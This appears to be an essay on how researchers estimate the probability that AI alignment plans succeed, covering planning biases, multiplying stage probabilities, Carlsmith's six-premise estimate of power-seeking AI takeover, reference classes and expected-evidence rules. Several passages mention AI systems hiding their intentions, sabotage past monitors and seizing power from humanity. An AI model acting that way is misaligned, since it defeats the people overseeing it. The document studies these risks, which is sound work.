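Most of the studies so far ask people to list things, but in experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to explain how things work. Participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, explained step by step how some of them worked, and then rated their understanding again, this time lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much stronger for explanations of how things work than for facts, procedures or stories.

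An alignment plan usually contains both a procedure and an explanation. The procedure might be to train the model, test it, and correct the problems the tests reveal. A researcher may know this part as well as she thinks she does. The explanation is the reason the corrected model should keep its new goals in an unfamiliar situation. If the illusion applies to AI researchers, their confidence should fall most when they try to write down the explanation. Herd's account fits this pattern, since his optimism faded when he worked through how an AI system would reason about its own goals.

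However, people can lose confidence in an explanation without losing confidence in the outcome. A person who discovers that she cannot explain how a lock works still has good reason to expect it to work, because she has used locks for years. Being unable to explain an alignment plan matters more if the plan has no such record, because the explanation is then most of the evidence that it will succeed.

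In another exercise, which the psychologist Gary Klein called a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down why. This resembles Christiano's search for failure stories, except that he uses a story to reject an algorithm, while a team usually uses a premortem to improve a plan it intends to carry out.

Experiments on a milder request, asking people to consider what might go wrong, have had mixed results. In their review, Wiese and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which people who thought about obstacles predicted longer completion times. In two older studies, a similar instruction made no difference. In another study, people wrote scenarios that departed from their original plans but didn't change their predictions. Wiese and colleagues suspect that people who want to finish early find reasons to dismiss the obstacles. People who imagine the task from an outside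 observer's position may do this less.

A premortem could get around that resistance, because a team that has agreed to suppose the project failed can't object that it won't. The obstacle studies don't test this, since their participants were never told to assume failure. If support theory is right, listing specific ways to fail without doing the same for success should make failure seem more likely, even to a team whose original estimate was correct. A team could reduce this bias by also supposing that the project succeeded and explaining why just as carefully.

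### Applying the results to safety plans

The planning fallacy applies most directly to the time a safety plan needs. If a team promised a monitoring method in 18 months and overran by the same proportion as the thesis students, it would take about 29 months. There is no reason to expect exactly that ratio, but even a smaller delay could leave the method unfinished when it was needed if the next generation of AI systems arrived after two years. Missing a predicted date was less serious for the students. In one study by Buehler and colleagues, most of those with a coursework deadline finished later than they had predicted, but 81% still met the deadline.

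The results are harder to apply to the chance that a plan succeeds, partly because leaving out a step can distort a probability much more than a duration. If someone estimates that a task will take 20 days but forgets a two-day step, the true total is 10% higher than her estimate. If she forgets an essential step that has a 50% chance of working, the plan's true chance of success is half her estimate.

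A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows whether estimates for alignment plans are usually too high or too low. Psychologists knew that people had been underestimating their weekly spending, so they could tell that listing expenses improved those predictions. They could tell that it made weekend predictions worse because they later saw the real amounts. No comparable set of finished alignment plans exists for highly capable AI. Someone who suspects that researchers are too optimistic needs other evidence, such as the record of other difficult engineering projects (the starting point of reference-class forecasting). The unpacking experiments cannot show that a researcher whose estimate fell has corrected an error, or that one whose estimate rose has been misled by a good story.

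The people in these studies also had some control over what they were predicting. A student who has promised to finish on Friday can stay up late on Thursday. AI researchers have similar control over how fast they work, but working harder at the last minute won't change what a neural network has already learned. Most participants were also students or online workers judging everyday tasks. AI researchers have more relevant knowledge, but they may also be more attached to their plans.

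A safety researcher also gets less feedback than the students, and may never find out whether she was right. Students learn within weeks whether they were late, though many repeat the mistake because they explain the last delay away. If the researcher abandons a plan because its details worry her, she won't learn whether it would have worked. If developers carry it out and the system seems well behaved, that may be because the plan succeeded or because the system is hiding its intentions.

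She could still get feedback on small parts of a plan, such as the quickly scored training methods in the trial by Chen and colleagues. Researchers could read the outline of a method and estimate the probability that it will reach a certain score, then read the full details, estimate again, and run it. After a few hundred predictions, they would know whether detail had made them more pessimistic on average and whether it had helped them predict which methods would work. The answer would apply to faults that people can already measure in small models, which are the easiest part of the problem to predict.

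## Turning a detailed plan into a probability

A researcher who has worked out a plan's steps can multiply their probabilities to estimate the plan's feasibility. The result depends heavily on how many steps she lists and on small differences in how she rates them. Ten steps at 90% each give 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while ten at 80% give about 11%.

### Splitting a step without learning anything

Her estimate should fall if she adds a step for a condition that the outline left out, but not if she only splits an existing step in two, because the plan hasn't changed. Suppose one of her ten steps is "the monitor stops sabotage", at 90%, and she splits it into "the monitor flags sabotage" and "someone acts on the flag in time". Each half needs about 95% for the pair to multiply to 90%. If she gives each half 90% out of habit, the pair falls to 81%. If she does this to all ten steps, her estimate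 for the whole plan falls from 35% to 12%.

Sometimes splitting a step does teach her something. When she writes down "someone acts on the flag", she may realise that the monitor will raise hundreds of false alarms a day and that staff will start to ignore it, which means her original 90% was too high. To check, she can return to the undivided step and ask whether she would still give it 90%. If she would, the lower figure comes from the way she divided the plan.

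### Silver's estimate for Trump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his pessimism about alignment, named the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump would have to get through the early free-for-all, closer scrutiny, the contests in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage, which makes his overall chance at most 0.5⁶, or a little under 2%.

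Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. This alone does not prove that 2% was too low, since events with a 2% chance do happen. His figures for the later stages are easier to fault. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75%. The Princeton Election Consortium judged afterwards, in *Did data journalism lose*, that his nomination had been nearly inevitable by early February. Some of the gap may reflect other news from those months, but Trump's survival was also evidence that he was a strong candidate.

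Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people forget to condition each stage on the ones before it, as the chain rule requires. Imagine a candidate who is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at every stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Each of the six stages, considered alone, has a 50% chance, and multiplying those gives 1.6%. But the candidate's actual chance of passing all six is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%,

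because anyone who passes the first stage is probably strong. The right figures to multiply are 50% for the first stage, 82% for the second and close to 90% for each one after that. An alignment plan can have the same structure. If a correction to an AI system holds in one unfamiliar situation, its developers probably understand the system fairly well, and their next correction has a better chance too.

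Even people who know the rule tend to apply it too weakly. Yudkowsky suspects that imagining Trump winning four stages changes a forecaster's mind much less than watching him win them.

People also avoid assigning high probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can push the answer towards zero, and a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to list more. To agree with the markets in March 2016, a forecaster had to give Trump about 87% at each of the two remaining stages, which can look reckless to someone who has read about overconfidence.

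Finally, people forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage, or that the outcome may not need every stage on the list. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case, but it matters more for a plan with fallbacks.

### Kaufman's defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example was a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman multiplied probabilities together and got a low chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, responds to the criticisms one at a time.

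He says he did condition each probability on the earlier steps, as a footnote in his post explained. His figure for the cryonics company going out of business, for instance, assumed that society had not collapsed first. He considered other routes, but thought physical revival had less than a 0.1% chance because the preserving chemicals are so toxic. That left one main path, scanning the brain and running it on a computer. He also wanted cryonics to work. He had chosen a threshold before building the model, and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it.

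Kaufman's first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he corrected this in a follow-up. He also agrees that it is very hard to fully absorb several imagined successes, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

Kaufman still thinks the method is good, because it makes people consider every step and helps them avoid the planning fallacy. His evidence is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict how many people who see an offer will buy. They estimate the share who continue at each step and multiply those shares together. Kaufman says this works far better than guessing the overall rate, though he gives no figures.

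The funnel works partly because each step has its own record. A shop can count how many of the customers who reached the checkout went on to pay. Those customers have already passed the earlier steps, so the count gives the correct conditional probability and nobody has to imagine it. Nobody has a similar count of highly capable AI systems that passed their safety tests and then kept their goals. By the chain rule, multiplying conditional probabilities is always valid, but supplying the right ones is hard. Yudkowsky advises people not to use the method at all, which seems too strong, because some plans do need many things to go right.

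### The reverse error

Listing many ways something could happen can also make it look too likely, if any one of them would be enough to cause it. Suppose a critic names ten independent ways for a plan to fail and gives each a 10% chance, because anything lower would feel dismissive. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a realistic figure for each were 2%, that chance would be only about 18%.

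Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example about superintelligence. Someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 might think 99% is a modest guess for humanity's chance of surviving it. But applying 99% to each of the next hundred years gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone in that time. The mistake is again in the conditioning. The estimate for 2093 should assume that humanity has survived until then, and people who had lived safely alongside superintelligence until 2092 would have good reason to expect another safe year.

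Harms was replying to a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, who had estimated a 2.6% risk of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI. The blogger multiplied five probabilities: a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that they are then able to defeat humanity. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and replied that he had conditioned each stage on the ones before it, and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all.

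Harms warns that you can believe you have conditioned on the earlier stages without having done it well enough. In the two alignment stages, for example, if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising their chance of failure from 30% to 60% doubles the final risk to 5.2%. Harms also points to routes the five stages leave out, such as people gradually losing power to AI systems without any open attack. The blogger had considered one other danger, deliberate misuse of AI, and put it at 8%, three times the figure his stages produced.

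### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the method to catastrophe more carefully than most. He asked whether AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

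| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
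| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the result at about 5% and later raised it. He considered the 5% a lower bound because AI could seize power even if some premises were false, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The result ranged from about 1% with his most optimistic inputs to about 40% with his most pessimistic, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

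He had also anticipated the objection that he had split the argument into too many premises. He warned that readers may not assume the earlier premises are true when estimating later ones, and that adding premises tends to lower the final probability, but he added that a shorter argument can leave some of its conditions unstated. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

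In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5% estimate comes mostly from the method. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of around 50%. Whatever the subject, multiplying these probabilities gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two.

Soares tried both versions himself. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a 77% chance of catastrophe, and gave the six premises numbers that multiply to 69%. He chose the numbers quickly and expected the longer list to produce the lower answer. Still, it is striking that his estimate dropped eight points even though he was warning against this effect.

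Those eight points are small next to the gap between the two men. Using the same three premises, Carlsmith gets about 5% and Soares 77%. Most of the difference comes from the last premise, that deployed misaligned systems would cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave it 20% and Soares 95%. Carlsmith's 20% combines several of his original premises, so any bias in those carries over, but the two also disagree about the facts. Soares thinks very few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but could not kill everyone. He also doubts that governments would respond well to a lesser disaster, and cites their response to COVID-19.

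Carlsmith was sympathetic to the argument about capability and said he was thinking of revising his fifth premise. Raising its probability from 40% to 80% would double his overall estimate to about 10%. The detailed breakdown is useful here because the objection applies to one conditional probability, and anyone can see how changing it affects the result.

Carlsmith replied that multiplying probabilities is the right method for claims that really are conjunctions, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument where its real uncertainties are. If one underlying fact would make several steps succeed together, that fact should be a separate premise. In Trump's case, the premise might have been that he was a very effective campaigner.

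### Estimating success and failure separately

Carlsmith had also reversed his argument to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95%. Soares objected that this tests nothing, because catastrophe on Carlsmith's account requires all six premises to be true, so avoiding it requires only one to be false. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance would put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 63 in 64.

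A better test is to list the conditions that must all hold for things to go well. In Soares's example, humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and work on it competently. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival, though he stresses that these are not his numbers. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but questioned whether survival requires all three conditions, since even a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem.

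His objection explains what the two products mean. The same method gave about 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival, so more than 70% of the probability belongs to neither. That remainder covers futures that fit neither list, such as a disaster that skips one of Carlsmith's premises or a lucky escape with only ten years to prepare. Treating the 5% as the whole risk counts all of those futures as safe, while treating the 22.5% as humanity's whole chance of survival counts them all as fatal.

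A researcher can do the same with a plan. Suppose its steps multiply to a 20% chance of success. She then writes a story of failure, in which a flaw survives testing (60%), nobody notices it before it does serious harm (60%), and no repair arrives in time (70%). That gives 25%. The other 55% covers everything else, including cases where a step fails and developers catch the problem. If she thinks 40% of those cases end well, her estimate for the plan with repairs allowed is

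0.20 + 0.55 × 0.40 = 42%.

The 40% is a judgement, and she may be unsure of it. But if she reported 20% as the plan's chance of success with repairs, she was unknowingly assuming that no repair would ever work, which is also a judgement.

### Choosing a reference class

All of these estimates are inside views. Reference-class forecasting is a systematic way to take the outside view. The forecaster finds completed cases that resemble the new one and starts from their success rate. If 12 of 30 comparable projects reached their goals, she starts at 40%. She adjusts that figure only if she has a specific reason to think her case is different. She doesn't have to list the steps, because the success rate already reflects projects that failed for reasons nobody foresaw.

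This works well when the reference class is obvious. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) generated questions about events in late 2025. They noticed that the answer was almost always no when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced intention within about three months. Someone whose safety plan needs a government to act that quickly could start their estimate from this pattern.

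The right reference class is often less obvious. In late 2015, polls favored Trump for the Republican nomination, but traditional signs of a strong candidate, such as fund-raising and the support of party leaders, favored someone else. Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* recalls that analysts who had committed to the traditional signs found it hard to accept the polls. Even with many past nominations to learn from, they had to decide which ones Trump's campaign resembled.

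Since nobody has yet aligned an AI system much more capable than its developers, AI safety forecasters have to borrow a reference class from another field, and each has an obvious weakness. Aircraft engineers have an excellent safety record, but they built it by investigating crashes, and an AI takeover might leave nobody to investigate. Computer security is closer in one way because it involves intelligent opponents, but defenders usually survive a breach and can fix the vulnerability. A forecaster could also look at ambitious research programmes with deadlines. An optimist and a pessimist can each choose a defensible reference class that supports the probability they already had in mind.

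Carlsmith raises two doubts about his own argument. He suspects that very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. He also notes that most of the people he talks to about AI risk already worry about it. Both are reasons to distrust a detailed story of catastrophe, but the doubt about specific pictures applies just as much to a detailed plan for preventing one.

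Bentham's Bulldog tried to take the outside view on each step of the argument for doom. Harms calls this nonsense, because anyone imagining a world where the first three stages have already happened is relying heavily on the inside view. Harms is right about most of these stages, since no one has a record of such worlds to consult. An outside view, if one is available, usually applies to the outcome of the whole project.

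### Combining the two views

Suppose the researcher's steps multiply to 15%, and the 30 comparable projects suggest 40%. One way to combine the two figures is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

- inside view: ln(0.15 / 0.85) ≈ −1.73
- outside view: ln(0.40 / 0.60) ≈ −0.41
- average: −1.07

Converting back gives odds of e^(−1.07), or about 0.34, and a probability of 0.34 / 1.34, or about 26%.

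An ordinary average gives 27.5%, so the choice of method hardly matters here. It matters much more when one estimate is extreme. If the steps had multiplied to 1%, the ordinary average with 40% would be 20.5%, but averaging the log-odds would give 8%. Because a tiny number from a long chain of steps greatly lowers the log-odds average, the researcher should check that the number doesn't just reflect how she divided the plan.

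Using equal weights means trusting both views equally. The answer falls to 20% if she gives the inside view three-quarters of the weight and rises to 32% if she gives it one-quarter. Normally she would set the weights by checking which view had done better on similar forecasts, but AI safety has no such record. The choice of reference class matters at least as much. If she had picked a class in which only 10% of projects succeeded, equal weights would give 12%.

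Averaging also assumes that the two views mostly interpret the same evidence differently. If they instead rested on separate evidence, and she had started at 50% before seeing either, she should multiply the odds. That gives 0.176 × 0.667 = 0.118, a probability of about 11%, which is lower than either view alone. If her inside view already allows for the poor record of similar projects, averaging counts that record twice. Averaging Carlsmith's result with a separate outside estimate would do the same, because he says that he tried to work his outside-view doubts into his six probabilities, "hazily".

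### Whether decomposition improves forecasts

Breaking a forecast into parts helps with only some problems. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong studied people who estimated a quantity by multiplying its parts, and expected this method to help only when the true value was extreme and people were very unsure of it. In data from two earlier studies, the method improved accuracy on nine problems of that kind but not on six others. Their new experiments, with 280 people and ten problems, supported the same conclusion.

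The chance that an alignment plan works is uncertain and may be extreme. When people estimate a quantity by breaking it into parts, they may guess too high on one part and too low on another, so the errors partly cancel. But someone who is reluctant to give high probabilities will guess too low at every step of a plan, and these errors compound when the probabilities are multiplied.

Other research concerns different kinds of decomposition. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews experiments in which people predicted a series such as monthly sales more accurately after separating the long-term trend from the seasonal pattern. This is useful for a business with years of data, but we can learn little from it about a plan nobody has tried.

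For *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), Gomez, Rios and colleagues asked 96 people in April 2019 to estimate the probability of three decisions, including whether the British prime minister Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. After giving a first estimate, participants judged how likely the move was to succeed and how likely success would have to be before the decision-maker would attempt it. They then estimated the original probability again. If someone thinks a move's chance of success is above the decision-maker's minimum, they should also think the decision-maker will probably attempt it.

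About 30% of the first forecasts contradicted the participant's own later answers, and nearly two-thirds of participants contradicted themselves at least once. After thinking about the parts, only 30% of participants changed their forecasts, and the changes fixed just 12.8% of the inconsistent judgements. Someone can list the parts without using them, so a researcher who keeps her original estimate after a detailed analysis has not necessarily confirmed it. The forecasts also covered only three events, which is too few to settle whether decomposition made them more accurate.

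Bosse and colleagues had many more events, but their forecasters were AI models. For 500 of their questions, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions that might help answer the main one. OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast these, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro then used the results to answer the main question. With the subquestions, Gemini's average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, where lower is better. Bosse and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of their resampled data sets. That version also used extra research, some of it done two days later, which may explain part of the improvement.

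The gain came entirely from calibration, where the error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. Discrimination got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083 on a scale where higher is better. Kruger and Evans found a similar pattern for everyday tasks. On the full set of questions, the models' forecasts had been too high, averaging 37% to 42% when only 29% of the events happened. Anything that lowered the forecasts toward that rate would therefore have improved calibration. A funder choosing among five alignment plans mainly needs to know which is most likely to work, and the subquestions did not make the model better at that kind of comparison.

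## Whether a fall in confidence should be expected in advance

A researcher who has worked out several plans and lost confidence each time may expect the same to happen with the next one. Whether she should lower her confidence before she starts depends on how far she expects it to move, as well as in which direction.

### The average change must be zero

The rule that settles this is conservation of expected evidence, which takes its name from *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007). A coherent reasoner's present credence equals the average of the credences they expect to hold later. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

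P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

The first product is the probability that H and E are both true, and the second is the probability that H is true and E is false. H can be true only in these two ways, so the products add up to P(H).

The rule allows people to predict whether their credence will probably rise or fall, although it is often taken to forbid this. Carlsmith explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that her credence is about to rise to 100%. She can't move to 100% in advance because there is also a 1% chance that her credence will drop to zero.

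The same holds for a plan. Suppose a researcher gives an outline a 60% chance of working. She thinks there is a 70% chance that detailed work will turn up a flaw and lower her estimate to 45%, and a 30% chance that it will turn up nothing and raise her estimate to 95%. Then

0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 95% = 60%.

She will probably become more pessimistic, and 60% is still the right estimate today. But if she looks back at earlier plans and finds that flaws usually took them down to 20%, the sum is

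0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 95% = 42.5%.

In that case she should have started at 42.5%, and she can make the correction before doing any of the work.

Counting how many people lost confidence therefore doesn't show whether average confidence fell. If 100 researchers were in the first position, about 70 would lose 15 points and 30 would gain 35. A survey that recorded only the direction of each change would show more than twice as many people losing confidence as gaining it, although the average had not changed. Accounts like Herd's give the direction of the change but not its size. Researchers who worked out a plan and were reassured may also have less reason to write about it.

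The rule also forbids counting every result as evidence for the same side. Yudkowsky gives the example of witch trials described in 1631 by the priest Friedrich Spee. Courts treated a bad life as proof of the accused woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. A critic of alignment plans would make the same mistake if he took each flaw he found as a reason for pessimism and each failure to find one as a sign that the flaw was well hidden. Carlsmith recalls hearing a worried researcher say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. If some results of an experiment would make someone more worried, other results must make him less worried.

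### How likely a large fall can be

The rule also limits how often a big change of mind can happen. Take a researcher who gives a plan an 80% chance, and let q be the probability that she will ever put it at 20% or lower. Imagine that she stops revising the first time she gets that low, and otherwise carries on until she knows the answer. Her average credence when she stops must still be 80%. In the q cases where she falls, it is at most 20%, and in the rest it is at most 100%. So

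0.2 × q + 1 × (1 − q) ≥ 0.8,

which gives q ≤ 0.25. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that close work will take her down to 20%, she isn't entitled to her 80%.

For a starting credence p and a lower level L, the same steps give a limit of (1 − p) / (1 − L):

| Starting credence | Greatest chance of ever falling to 50% | Greatest chance of ever falling to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 6% |
| 80% | 40% | 25% |
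| 60% | 80% | 50% |

The limit is tighter the more confident a person is at the start. The researcher in the first example of this kind went from 25% to 6.25%, and a coherent person could have given a fall that large an 80% chance of happening. A fall from a low estimate is therefore poor evidence that the estimate was wrong. A fall from 95% to 20% is much better evidence, because someone whose 95% was justified would see it at most about one time in 16.

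According to Carlsmith, nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their credence will grow x times, so the chance of a doubling is at most 50% and the chance of a tenfold rise is at most 10%. He applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk of catastrophe from AI at one in five million. Anyone with that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that they will ever see evidence that raises it above 0.2%. The same limit applies to people who are nearly sure of catastrophe, so someone at 99.99% should think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99% or lower.

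### Why Carlsmith thought his 5% was too low

Carlsmith used this reasoning on himself. Nearly all of the 5% risk in his 2021 report depended on its first premise, that people would be able to build the relevant systems by 2070, which he had put at 65%. The report therefore implied that if such systems did arrive, he would on average put the risk at

0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 8%.

He then asked himself how worried he would be when facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he expected to be much more than 8% worried. Since he already thought such machines would probably be built, he had no reason to wait for them before raising his estimate.

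In his view, the trouble was that a distant event doesn't feel real. He gives an example with made-up numbers. Someone is 80% sure that a certain future model will be frighteningly capable. From a distance, they guess that the risk of catastrophe would be 20% if so and 10% if not, which makes 18% overall. But if they would in fact say 50% once they had the model in front of them, their estimate today should be

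0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

Someone could exploit the gap with a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. Today this person would agree to sell the ticket for $30 on the condition that the model turns out to be frightening, because they expect it to be worth only $20 to them in that case. If the model does turn out to be frightening, the ticket will be worth $50 to them, and they will have to sell it for $30.

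Carlsmith noticed himself reacting in this way to things he had fully expected. In April 2023 he saw a paper in which 25 artificial agents in a small simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that he lived in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he would see something like this, and a friend had more or less predicted it to him.

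An outline can be distant in the same sense. A researcher who reads "verify that the model's goals are stable" can ask herself how confident she expects to be after writing down who will verify them and how. If she expects to be much less confident, she can lower her confidence now, before writing out those details.

Someone who expects to lose confidence later should lower it now only if her later view deserves more trust than her present one. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self, who will have seen more. He also trusts the view of people closer to the events when others can accept a fact without fully grasping it. For example, he says a soldier on the ground knows better what a casualty is than a journalist who has the right casualty count. His exception is someone with a phobia of flying, who knows she will think a crash far more likely once she is on the plane. She should not raise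 her estimate today because of that.

How much a researcher should trust the view she will hold after working through a plan depends on the evidence she expects to find. If she expects to be able to name the step that fails, her later view probably deserves her trust. If she expects only that a long list of steps will make her uneasy, the experiments on unpacking give her a reason to discount that view. Carlsmith adds that she must also be willing to defer to her future self when that self is less frightened. If she defers only when it is more frightened, she repeats the mistake of the courts Spee described.

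### Rises and falls that are legitimate

Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect to become more confident in what they already believe. On this view, a researcher who gives a plan a 20% chance of working would normally expect her estimate to drop, since she thinks the plan will probably fail and expects to find signs of that. If she notices instead that skeptics like her keep getting more hopeful, her 20% estimate may be wrong.

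There are exceptions, including one he borrows from Katja Grace, another researcher on AI risk. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will pass a sign after a mile that says so. If there is, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is now 0.8 × 10% = 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%. There is a 20% chance that you will see the sign, and your estimate will fall to zero. The average is still 8%, but you should expect to become more worried about dying, even though you also expect to survive.

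Someone with a moderate view about AI, for example, may think that AGI will probably arrive by 2070, that it would then carry a small risk of killing everyone, and that little can be learned about that risk beforehand. They should grow somewhat more worried as the years pass without the technology stalling. Similarly, the researcher at 60% thinks that her plan will probably work but that she will probably lose confidence in it, because mild flaws are common in plans that succeed.

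Carlsmith attaches two conditions. First, the clue that separates good outcomes from bad ones must come late. A boatman who could hear a big waterfall from a mile away would not meet this condition. Second, the expected rise in the estimate is small, from 8% to 10%. If a boatman's estimate jumps to 50% when he passes the one-mile point, the missing sign doesn't explain the jump. Either he has learned something else or his 8% was wrong.

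### Changing one's mind by thinking

All of this assumes that the researcher observes some E, but detailed work on a plan may bring no new observation. Her estimate can fall even though she has the same facts as before. Standard probability theory rules this out because it assumes a perfectly coherent reasoner, who has already drawn every conclusion that her evidence supports.

Carlsmith uses an imaginary dialogue to show how badly the theory fits people here. Somebody demands to know the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other person says one in 10⁵⁰, gets laughed at, and changes her answer to one in 10⁴⁰. Her estimate has risen ten-billion-fold, and by the 1/x rule she should have given such a rise less than one chance in ten billion. But she had no settled beliefs about how her own next thought might change the number, so it would be silly to accuse her of ignoring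 evidence.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. In a 1977 paper on computer chess, the statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic" for probabilities that change through thought or calculation alone. A chess program has the full position and all the rules, which together determine the result of perfect play. But it can't search every line of play, so it has to estimate its probability of winning, and that estimate changes as it searches further ahead.

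Good's idea allows analysis to reasonably change an estimate, but does not by itself imply that the changes must average zero. A chess program might regularly overrate sacrifices when it looks two moves ahead and lower their scores when it looks ten moves ahead. Its programmer could measure the usual drop and subtract it from the two-move score. Until someone notices the pattern, this predictable drift is just a limitation of the program.

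*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) went further by describing an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them as it computes. The probabilities can be treated as prices in a market, where a ticket that pays $1 if a statement is true costs 30 cents when the statement's probability is 30%. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

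Such a trader could exploit predictable drift. If further computation lowered the price of some recognisable kind of statement by ten cents on average, she could sell early, buy back later, and repeat this forever. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, in the limit, the algorithm's current probability for a statement matches its own expectation of its later probability. A conservation rule therefore also holds for reasoning without new evidence. For example, the probability that an uncomputed digit of π is a 7 is 10%, and calculating the digit will change it to either 0% or 100%. A fall is 90% likely, but the expected probability after the calculation is still 10%.

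The guarantee is much weaker than the ordinary rule. It holds only in the long run, and the algorithm can do badly for any finite time before that. It covers only patterns simple enough for a fast trader to spot, and the algorithm is far too slow to use in practice. If a researcher's confidence falls unexpectedly on one plan, that does not necessarily mean she did anything wrong. But if her estimates have dropped after each of 30 similar analyses and she still hasn't adjusted her starting point, she is failing to correct for a pattern that such a trader could repeatedly exploit.

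Short-term swings, like those in Carlsmith's own estimate, are a separate matter. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their estimates depend on which part they are thinking about. If she is right, a single estimate made after detailed work may reflect whatever the researcher had in mind at the time. An average of estimates made on several days would then be more reliable.

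Carlsmith also warns against using the rule to resist a change of mind. He more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it, and under the rule he should have given such an increase less than a 50% chance in 2021. He isn't sure that he had received enough bad news to justify it. His earlier estimate may have been wrong, in which case he thinks it best to say "oops" and adopt the better number. The rule can show that one of a person's two estimates was off, but not which one.

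### The optimizer's curse

Another reason to expect a fall applies even to someone whose estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. Researchers choose to work out the plan that looks best, and it may look best partly because they happened to overestimate it. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse.

Imagine three plans that each have a true chance of 30%. A researcher estimates each of them from its outline, and her errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking plan will therefore have an average estimate of

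30% + 0.85 × 10 ≈ 38.5%.

If she works that plan out in enough detail to find its true chance of success, her confidence in it will fall by 8.5 points on average. With ten plans to choose from, it would fall by about 15.

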